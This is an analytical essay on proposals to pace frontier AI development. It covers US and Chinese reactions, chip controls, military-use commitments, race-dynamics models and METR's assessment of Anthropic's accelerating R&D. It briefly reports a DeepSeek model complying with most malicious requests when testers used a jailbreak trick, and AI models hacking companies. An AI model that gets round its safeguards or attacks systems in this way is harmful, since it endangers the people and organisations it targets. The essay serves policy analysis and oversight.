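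Amodei wants the US government to give frontier developers waivers from antitrust rules so that they can coordinate. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Altman said OpenAI could begin addressing safety without an exemption. Both may be right. A company needs no permission to let in outside evaluators or pause its own training, but an agreement between companies to limit the rate of progress is much closer to an agreement to limit output, which antitrust law restricts.

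Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, defines pacing in a way that could reduce the problem. According to Axios, she argued that it means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not delaying for a fixed period. Developers that agreed on a test to pass before release, each at its own speed, would have a better legal case than developers that agreed on a release date. Agreeing on a test could still break the law if the developers designed it to keep competitors out.

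Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, argues that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. His company competes with them, but the objection is serious because companies that meet to agree on a sensible safety test could also quietly agree on when each will launch. A narrow waiver could cover only safety tests and incident reports, and require officials to attend the meetings and minutes to be published. Such a waiver would do little for a developer that wants its rivals to pause, unless the government also approved the pause.

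## How governments respond to steps taken by companies

If Washington did approve a joint pause by American developers, Beijing would still have to decide what the pause meant, because the developers could speak only for themselves. Anthropic can delay its own next model, but it can't stop the US government from buying a similar one elsewhere or promise how the next administration will behave. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) point out in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that militaries and defence ministries historically handled confidence-building. They think the role of private developers complicates this work, but that the work can't succeed without them.

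If an American company is almost as likely to pause whether or not the US government would return restraint, its pause gives Beijing little evidence about the government. Suppose Beijing puts the chance that the US government would return restraint at 40 per cent, and the company has a 50 per cent chance of pausing if the government would and a 45 per cent chance if it would not. Seeing a pause then raises Beijing's estimate only to about 43 per cent, even if Beijing is certain that the company is sincere.

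A foreign government may also suspect that the company is acting for its home government. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese robotics researcher, argued in September 2026 that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as decisive for national security. Anthropic's record gives Beijing some grounds for that suspicion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites reports from June that the company had placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. That month, the Commerce Department also ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its newest models. A Chinese analyst could reasonably conclude that Anthropic is useful to the American government and has little control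 over it.

Company disclosures can help governments in a crisis. Shoker and colleagues note that a government that blames an incident on a flaw in a model is easier to believe if the developer had already publicly disclosed the flaw. A foreign government needs only to see that the disclosure came before the incident, and doesn't have to trust anyone's intentions.

### Two governments reject the same essay

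Amodei published his call for pacing on 12 September 2026. The state-run Global Times responded the next day with an editorial calling it a "Cold War playbook". The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes the editorial's accusation that Amodei really wanted to curb China's development and shut the country out of global AI governance. The Global Times is a nationalist tabloid, so its tone is a poor indicator of what Chinese diplomats will accept, but the ministries took a similar line. The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony", treating a chief executive's blog post as American policy.

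The foreign ministry was more careful. On 14 September its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Asked a day later about the American calls to slow down, he said safeguards needed strengthening promptly so that AI does not get out of control. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) also reports him saying that no single country or enterprise could find effective solutions alone. He pointed to a new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the authorities had released that Monday. China's government therefore shares at least some of the fear behind Amodei's proposal, but its stated objection is to an American company and its allies setting the terms.

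It is unclear whether Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, was responding to the pacing proposal when he accused certain nations of citing national security to restrict others' access to advanced technology. The Insider, summarising The Washington Post, presents his essay as a response, while KPBS reports it as a separate warning. The essay appeared on 13 September in a magazine under China's internet regulator, within a day of Amodei's article, and was probably finished before Amodei's came out.

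Chen's essay is informative even if he had not heard of the proposal. He warned that foreign organisations could now find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking, threatening China's critical infrastructure. Slower development would do little to ease this fear, because the models that worry him already exist and American agencies may be using them.

President Trump rejected the proposal on 14 September. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). RedState's *Trump* (2026) gives more of his post, in which he said Washington already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. His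 adviser David Sacks had been arguing almost the opposite, that regulation would make Anthropic richer.

Trump's main argument was that only China would be happy about a slowdown. He also had economic reasons to oppose one. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5 per cent of US GDP in 2027, and AI stocks fell the week the essay appeared. A government that depends on this spending for growth has reason to resist a pause even if it expects China to pause too.

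The US government treated the proposal as helping China, while the Chinese government treated it as hostile to China. Trump objected to the slowdown, and the Chinese authorities objected to the measures that Amodei had attached to it.

### Chip controls in the same essay

Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to stop smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad. He also wanted action against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers from another developer's model. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible".

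ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) summarises the Global Times's main objection, which was that Amodei would first strangle Chinese development to widen the gap and only then negotiate a slowdown. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by KPBS, asked what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China to work with it on frontier safety while denying it the computing power to work at the frontier.

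In the example above, a pause alone raised Beijing's estimate from 0.4 to 0.43. A pause combined with a call for tighter controls is probably more likely to come from a country that wants to dominate. Suppose the chance of that combination is 30 per cent under a government that would return restraint and still 45 per cent under one that would not. The announcement then lowers the estimate to 0.31, and Beijing trusts Washington less than if Amodei had written nothing.

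There is still a serious case for pairing voluntary restraint with export controls on chips, because the leader's restraint can last only as long as its lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If American developers slowed to half speed while the Chinese company continued at full speed, the lead would last 12 months. If export controls also cut the Chinese company's speed by a quarter, the gap would close half as fast and the lead would last 24 months. On this view, chip controls give safety research the time it needs.

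The calculation depends on the size of the American lead and on how much the controls slow China down, and both are uncertain. Trump said in September that the lead was between one and two years, while KPBS reported that by some measures Chinese models are already just as capable. NDTV notes that Chinese developers have kept narrowing the gap despite the controls, partly by renting American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The controls also risk retaliation, since China can restrict the rare earths that American manufacturers need.

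Pairing the slowdown with a plan to keep China behind also had a domestic purpose, since it makes American politicians more likely to accept a slowdown. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei insisted no slowdown should let China overtake. Trump agreed about staying ahead but rejected the slowdown. The pairing may have worked better on Congress and on the other American developers, whose chief executives endorsed the call within a day.

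Leaving the controls out of the essay would probably have gained little in Beijing, because Anthropic had long been asking for them. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to advanced chips the most significant controllable factor that could let China's Communist Party close the gap. He also said Anthropic had barred customers anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese entities. In May 2026 Anthropic published a paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI. Chinese officials who had read any of this would have discounted a friendlier essay. The pledge offered China little reassurance to begin with, and pairing it with the controls seems to have removed even that.

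The essay doesn't seem to have stopped the American and Chinese governments from talking. Their officials had already planned to discuss frontier AI risks in mid-September, and their leaders agreed on a dialogue less than two weeks after the essay was published.

A different kind of pairing might reassure China more. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted puts export controls inside a coalition led by the United States and China, which would use them to deny chips to anyone who refuses to join. China would then face controls if it stayed out, but would gain something by joining. The parts of Amodei's essay that the Chinese press discussed offered China no comparable way to earn relief from controls. But it would be hard to grant relief safely before anyone could verify how the chips were being used.

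Amodei did describe agreements that would need less trust. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* lists them in his order of difficulty:

1. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
2. Testing of models before release for cyber and biological dangers, possibly through a global standards body.
3. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.
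4. Full pacing or a pause.

He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each side keep its deterrent. The first item does not depend on settling the chip dispute, since neither government gains much from letting its companies help terrorists. The last two depend on settling it, because a country that believes it is behind will suspect that a limit on speed is meant to keep it behind.

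### What governments have promised each other

A government can make promises about nuclear weapons that no company can, because it controls the weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said in a joint paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The three allies asked for nothing in return, so the step was unilateral. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment.

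In November 2024 in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China followed the Western example after about two years, but with narrower wording. The 2024 text covers only the decision itself, while the 2022 text would also require human control over AI systems that help inform it, such as one that filtered early-warning data for a president.

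The later talks went further in subject and less far in writing.

| Date | Governments | Substance | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Human control of actions critical to informing and executing nuclear use | A joint written paper |
| November 2024 | United States, China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Each government's written account |
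| September 2026 | United States, China | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | Each government's written account |
| November 2026 | United States, China | Human involvement in military decisions made with AI | A US official's television interview |
| November 2026 | United States, China | "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump's remarks to reporters |

The September text is short. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet saying that the United States and China had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. They would hold the next exchange by November and establish a channel for incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that China's account included the channel and an agreement to sign a memorandum on crisis communication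 between the two militaries. None of these commitments limits what anyone may build, and Trump told reporters the same day that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

A channel can still be useful. Shoker and colleagues mention that after invading Ukraine, Russia kept notifying the United States of missile launches through a Cold War data exchange. The United States could similarly use the AI channel to explain what happened if an American model hacked a Chinese company, as models have already done to companies in the West. But Beijing would have to believe the explanation, which the channel can't prove.

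The main evidence for the November understanding on military decisions is the account of Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He added that AI should not have autonomy over major military actions. The Chinese state news agency reported only that Xi had spoken of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, which could mean much less. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

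Trump's joint guardrails are even vaguer. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody has announced what they would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. They are a notable change of tone for Trump, who had said two months earlier that he was the only guardrail AI needed. In the same remarks, he said he wanted China to get only older American chips and would accept selling it none.

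None of these statements is good evidence of a government's intentions, because a government that planned to automate its nuclear forces could have signed the 2022 paper or the 2024 statement just as easily, and no inspector can look at the software in another country's command bunkers. The statements are still useful because they give officials agreed words to build on and make it more awkward for a military to propose the opposite. The oral commitments of November 2026 serve even these purposes poorly, because the two sides could later disagree about what their leaders promised.

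### One supplier's limits on military use

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department is an example of a company setting a limit on military use that its own government has not accepted. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that future AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to nearly all uses but wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that the law did not yet account for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human.

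The department replied that it had no plans to do either, but that a private supplier could not decide how the military used lawful tools. Anthropic's supporters sometimes underrate this argument. Voters can remove a government but have no say over a company's terms of service. But suppliers routinely refuse to guarantee products for uses they consider unsafe, and the department was free to buy elsewhere.

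Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to drop its exceptions. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or to compel it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a law meant for essential goods. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was indispensable. When the deadline passed, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the military six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation.

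xAI had already accepted the department's terms for classified work, and OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the deadline. Altman had said that he shared Anthropic's limits and had asked the department to offer every company the same terms. OpenAI's contract allowed use for all lawful purposes and stated the limits largely by reference to existing law and policy. OpenAI said it would keep control of its technical safeguards. After criticism, Altman conceded that the deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy, and OpenAI added firmer wording against surveillance of Americans. Google reportedly reached an agreement for classified work on broadly similar terms in April.

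A limit set by one supplier restrains a government only if every other capable supplier also keeps it. If four suppliers each have an independent 50 per cent chance of keeping it, the chance that all four do is about 6 per cent. The real chance was probably lower, because the first refusal made the contract more valuable to the others and the government's response made refusal more frightening.

Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's order, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law. In September, ABC News still described the Pentagon as trying to label Anthropic a security risk, while RedState wrote that the Pentagon had barred the company from government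 use. Both descriptions fit the split rulings and suggest that neither side had won seven months after the deadline.

Rival developers and prospective recruits learned from the episode that Anthropic would lose government business to keep a limit, while foreign ministries learned that the US government would punish a company for insisting on one. Anthropic's restraint could not have reassured the Chinese government much, because other American companies were supplying the US military within days.

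But the department's dispute was over who sets the limit, and the government may still accept the limit itself. In November Bessent described an understanding with China against autonomy in major military actions, which overlaps with one of the two exceptions Anthropic had refused to give up. If the government put that understanding in writing, it would restrict the military's use of OpenAI's and xAI's models as well as Claude.

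### What Chinese developers have promised

Chinese companies have also made safety commitments. Zhipu, a developer in Beijing, joined the 2024 Seoul commitments but did not publish a safety framework by the deadline. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed AI safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance close to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them before release, protect their data and infrastructure, be more transparent, and support research on frontier risks.

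The Chinese text closely resembles what Western developers had pledged. The biggest difference is that it sets no level of danger at which a company would stop developing a model. A signatory could therefore keep every promise and still release a model that its own tests had shown to be dangerous.

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a risk management framework that does contain such thresholds, including for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The laboratory also published tests of several models against them. However, it is not one of China's leading commercial developers, and its framework does not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba. That September, DeepSeek described safety tests of its R1 model in a peer-reviewed article in Nature.

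Outsiders can check some of this unusually well because DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, which foreign laboratories can then test without permission. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. An American agency has an interest in American models doing better, but anyone who doubts the DeepSeek result can download the model and repeat the test.

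Outsiders can't tell from published weights whether a company has a working safety team, what it found before release or what it is training now. Chinese law requires developers to assess the safety of public chatbots and file information with the regulator, so the Chinese government has more insight into its companies than the US government has into some American ones. But foreigners don't see those filings, and the December 2024 commitments don't provide for an outside evaluator. An American developer deciding whether to slow down therefore has to guess about the next Chinese model, even though it can test the last one.

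## When openness speeds up the race or gives away secrets

If American and Chinese developers told each other more about their next models, they would have less to guess about, but they might also race harder, depending largely on what they disclose. A developer that publishes its monitoring methods or its account of an accident shows rivals how safely it works. If it publishes its latest test scores, or how quickly they are rising, rivals learn how far it has got and may cut their own safety work to keep up. If it explains where the improvement came from, rivals can copy it.

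Information that warns the public is hard to separate from information that helps rivals. When Anthropic explained in April 2026 why it was keeping Claude Mythos Preview from the public, it warned people about the model's hacking abilities but also told rivals that such a model was possible.

### Why knowing a rival's capability can raise the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the best-known argument that this knowledge is dangerous. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

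A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *d* to the laggard, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard prefers to let the leader win as long as *s* is no higher than *d*/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at *d*/*e*, or at the maximum of 1 if *d*/*e* is higher.

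If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it can't respond to the gap. Armstrong and colleagues' formula then gives a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), again capped at 1.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.2, the laggard has 0.9 and enmity is 1. If the teams don't know each other's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If they do know, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3 because the gap is only 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent. But if the laggard's capability is only 0.2, the gap is 1, and a leader that knows this can choose complete safety. At this level of enmity, openness makes the leader more careful whenever the laggard has less than half the leader's capability.

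The averages over all possible pairs of capabilities, worked out from the same formulas, are as follows.

| Chance of disaster with two teams | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

With enmity of 1, openness lowers the risk when the gap is large and raises it when the gap is small. These effects would cancel out on average, but a leader can't be more than completely safe, so widening the gap beyond 1 adds no safety. With enmity of 0.5, openness lowers the risk because a laggard that can see it is behind gives up more readily. The usual summary of the paper, that more information means more danger, is therefore too simple even for the paper's own model.

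The zeros in the table apply only to teams that don't know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this roughly described the situation in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now have test scores for their own models, so the realistic comparison is between teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's.

### When information lowers the risk

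Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. In its model of two states, a state with a lead of *L* (after subtracting safety) wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*mL*)), where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 86 per cent when it is 6, and almost 100 per cent when it is 20.

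In their main example, which has high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below 6. When luck matters more, cutting safety does less to improve a state's chances of winning, and two states that know they are close in capability have the most reason to stop cutting it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think small leads become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work, and secrecy had set in. AI developers can now predict fairly well how much extra computing power will improve a model, which suggests that small leads in AI have become more decisive. But the lead has changed hands several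 times without anyone winning outright, so a small lead may be worth less than the developers think.

The paper's historical cases somewhat support the idea that the size of the gap matters. In October 1957 the Soviet Union showed a modest lead by launching Sputnik, and the United States rushed to launch its own satellite within four months. In the missile race, Soviet leaders boasted of a large lead without showing it. American estimates put the Soviet Union far ahead, and the United States hurried to build missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4.

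But the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so knowing it was ahead did not make it stop. These cases also mostly concern how fast states built things, while the model is about how much safety they gave up.

A large, visible gap may also provoke a hostile laggard. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier version of that model, a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. Before advertising its lead to calm a rival, a leader should therefore consider how much the rival fears losing.

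The laggard's conduct matters even if it loses the race, because several developers test and use dangerous models along the way. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model to cover this. Suppose the loser's precautions count for half of overall safety, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own capability. Each state then chooses 45 per cent less safety than if only the winner's precautions counted, unless it was already choosing complete safety. States choose less safety because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit.

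Fudenberg and Koh's model seems to support the opposite conclusion, because joint restraint can collapse if firms take too long to reveal new AI models. But its firms are already restraining themselves and need to spot cheating early enough to respond, while in the race models there is no restraint to protect. Disclosing capabilities is therefore most useful once rivals have begun to hold back, and most dangerous when they are close together and still racing.

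### What an inspection gives away

Even when rivals want to restrain each other, inspections may expose too much. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections under any arms deal must be likely enough to detect cheating to deter it, but must reveal so little else that the inspecting side doesn't gain by breaking the deal and using what it has learned.

A simplified example shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose a developer that cheats gains 3 if nobody notices and loses 2 if it is caught. On average, it loses by cheating only if the chance of detection is above 60 per cent. Suppose a rival could gain 5 from learning all the developer's secrets, but would lose 2 by breaking the deal. The rival is better off breaking it once inspections expose more than 40 per cent of the secrets' value.

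| Form of access | Chance of detecting cheating | Share of secrets exposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reports only | 20% | 5% | The developer cheats |
| Scheduled visits | 50% | 30% | The developer cheats |
| Free access to staff and files | 90% | 70% | The rival exploits what it learns |

None of these options works, even if both sides sincerely want a deal. Better verification technology could make one possible. A method that detected 75 per cent of cheating and exposed 20 per cent of the secrets would be enough.

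Coe and Vaynman find this tradeoff in three rivalries that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which governments could count through espionage without inspections.

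Governments can also use security as an excuse to avoid a deal they don't want, as van der Vink and Paine thought American administrations did with nuclear tests. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks would have less to object to if inspections could safely prove compliance. In a later book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that leadership changes or social unrest can create the uncertainty that makes rivals willing to sign.

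For AI, the tradeoff depends on what inspectors need to see. Model weights are extremely valuable to a thief, because anyone who copies them has the model. But an inspector can often test a model without holding its weights, as in Google's trial of double-blind evaluation. Inspections risk theft mainly when they require access to the machines that store the weights.

Training methods are harder to protect because a useful idea may fit in a sentence, and an evaluator can't unlearn it after a visit. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR partly for this reason, even though an evaluator may need that information to judge how dangerous a model is.

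Data-centre locations are less secret, since the largest sites are hard to hide and companies often announce them. Inspectors who go inside to count chips would also learn about the power supply, cooling and guards, which could help a saboteur or a foreign air force. A commercial rival would gain little from these details, so a developer might accept an inspector from another American company but reasonably refuse one from a foreign government.

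Training methods probably present the worst tradeoff of the three. Governments could partly avoid this tradeoff by copying the warship treaties and limiting things outsiders can already observe, such as the number of very large data centres. But such limits would be crude, because more efficient methods let developers train a more capable model on the same chips.

### How METR measured Anthropic's speed

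METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), made public on 5 November 2026, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR did the work between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic says this assessment is separate from the embedded evaluation it pledged in September.

Anthropic gave METR the test scores of unreleased models and figures on its computing power, the efficiency of its algorithms and its spending on AI agents. METR also saw staff surveys and held about 15 interviews, according to extracts that thezvi reproduces in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused to provide relevant information in a few cases.

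The headline figure comes from METR's comparison of how quickly Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one. METR measured improvement on Anthropic's version of an index created by the research group Epoch AI, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number.

The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Anthropic had finished training three such models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

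METR was much surer of some findings than of others.

| Question | METR's answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster are index scores rising? | 1.9 times the earlier rate | 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| How much faster are models improving at well-specified tasks? | About twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |
| Did faster growth in training compute cause this? | No | Confident |
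| How much of it is due to AI helping with research? | Most of it, perhaps 80% | Very uncertain |
| Will anything stop further progress in the next 12 months? | METR saw no major bottleneck | Not confident |

The range from 1.3 to 3 matters for anyone planning a pause. Six weeks at Anthropic's current speed would equal about 12 weeks at its old speed under the central estimate, but the true figure could be anywhere from 8 to 18 weeks.

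If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra speed, then without AI, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR based its estimate of AI's share partly on interviews and surveys, which are hard to interpret. In informal Slack polls, staff using the latest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't produce an equal gain for the company. If AI made half the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, all the work together would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

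METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of surveys in May, when it said that readers could learn little about overall risk from one staff survey, partly because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse.

The index could also be misleading. Infobae notes that it covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in work where people disagree about the right answer. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more research tasks. METR's staff disagreed about the evidence, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and thezvi says the team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased its findings.

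Public data offer a partial check. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. This makes METR's result more plausible. But Epoch was studying the whole field several months earlier, so its result does not confirm that Anthropic's speed had doubled or that AI was the main cause.

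### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't already public. Anthropic kept METR's main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made these redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

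Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

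The safety argument is sound for some of the evidence. A competitor who saw how much each change to an algorithm improved a model would know which changes to try. But Anthropic's commercial interests would have led it to remove the same passages, and a reader can't tell which reason was decisive. In future, METR could record the reason for each redaction, even if it can't describe the removed text.

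The safety argument also applies to the headline that Anthropic left in. If a rival learns that AI has helped to double the leader's speed, it has a reason to put more of its own staff and chips into automating research, even if it doesn't know how the leader did it. The news was probably less useful to OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, which was already trying to build an AI researcher by March 2028. Both companies had also been saying that AI was speeding up their work. Developers further behind may have learned more from it.

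The announcement also came while Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public, when evidence of rapid progress could attract investors. It was more credible than an advertisement because an outside body had reached the conclusion, but it required little sacrifice from the company.

There were still good reasons to publish. Lawmakers can't judge proposals for pacing AI development if they don't know how fast it is moving, and outsiders can't see the most capable models. METR's access also let it check Anthropic's own account. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed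 little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The redactions mostly hurt people who want to reach their own conclusions. METR acknowledges that both its researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine the evidence, and that much of it has several plausible interpretations. Another researcher who saw the redacted data might conclude that the real figure is 1.3, or that something other than AI explains most of the change. Without the data, the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thinks ideal.

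### Ways to disclose less

A developer can tell an evaluator everything and publish only the conclusions, which is roughly what Anthropic did. This approach is the most flexible because the evaluator can follow up on surprising answers. METR changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detail, and it could hardly have done so with a questionnaire written in advance. Its criticism of the August report also shows that an evaluator can contradict a developer without revealing the developer's secrets.

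But the disclosure reassures only people who trust the evaluator. Letting a second organisation study the same evidence would help, particularly if it had different funders and reached its conclusions separately. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report, which would at least let elected officials see what the public can't.

Each new reader is also another possible source of leaks. METR's *Updates* page describes two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Still, an organisation that holds secrets from several frontier developers is an attractive target, and it probably has less money for security than the companies it evaluates.

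Delaying publication helps protect a developer's methods, but it gives rivals outdated information about the developer's speed. A training technique loses much of its value once competitors have found it themselves, so a developer might safely release the evidence after a year or two. In the meantime, it could publish a hash of the full report, which would later prove that nobody had altered the text. But a developer that has doubled its speed makes what used to be a year's progress in six months, and a rival that has to decide now whether to slow down can't wait a year or two for the evidence.

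A developer could also let an evaluator combine its figures with those of other companies. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company and merge the results into public assessments of the whole industry. This could inform lawmakers without showing two close competitors how close they are, which is the knowledge that causes the harm in the race models.

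An average hides outliers, though. If four developers average 1.5 times their old speed, all four may be at 1.5, or one may be at 3 and the others at 1. Each developer can also use the average to learn about the rest. One whose own figure is 1 can work out that the other three average about 1.7. With only two developers, each could calculate the other's figure exactly, so aggregation offers little secrecy at a frontier with so few companies.

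The option that best protects secrets is a proof that reveals only whether a developer complied. A sealed facility like the one Cankaya and colleagues propose could re-run a sample of a developer's work and release only a verdict, such as "no training run exceeded the agreed limit". This comes closest to avoiding Coe and Vaynman's tradeoff, because a rival could gain confidence without learning how the developer trains its models.

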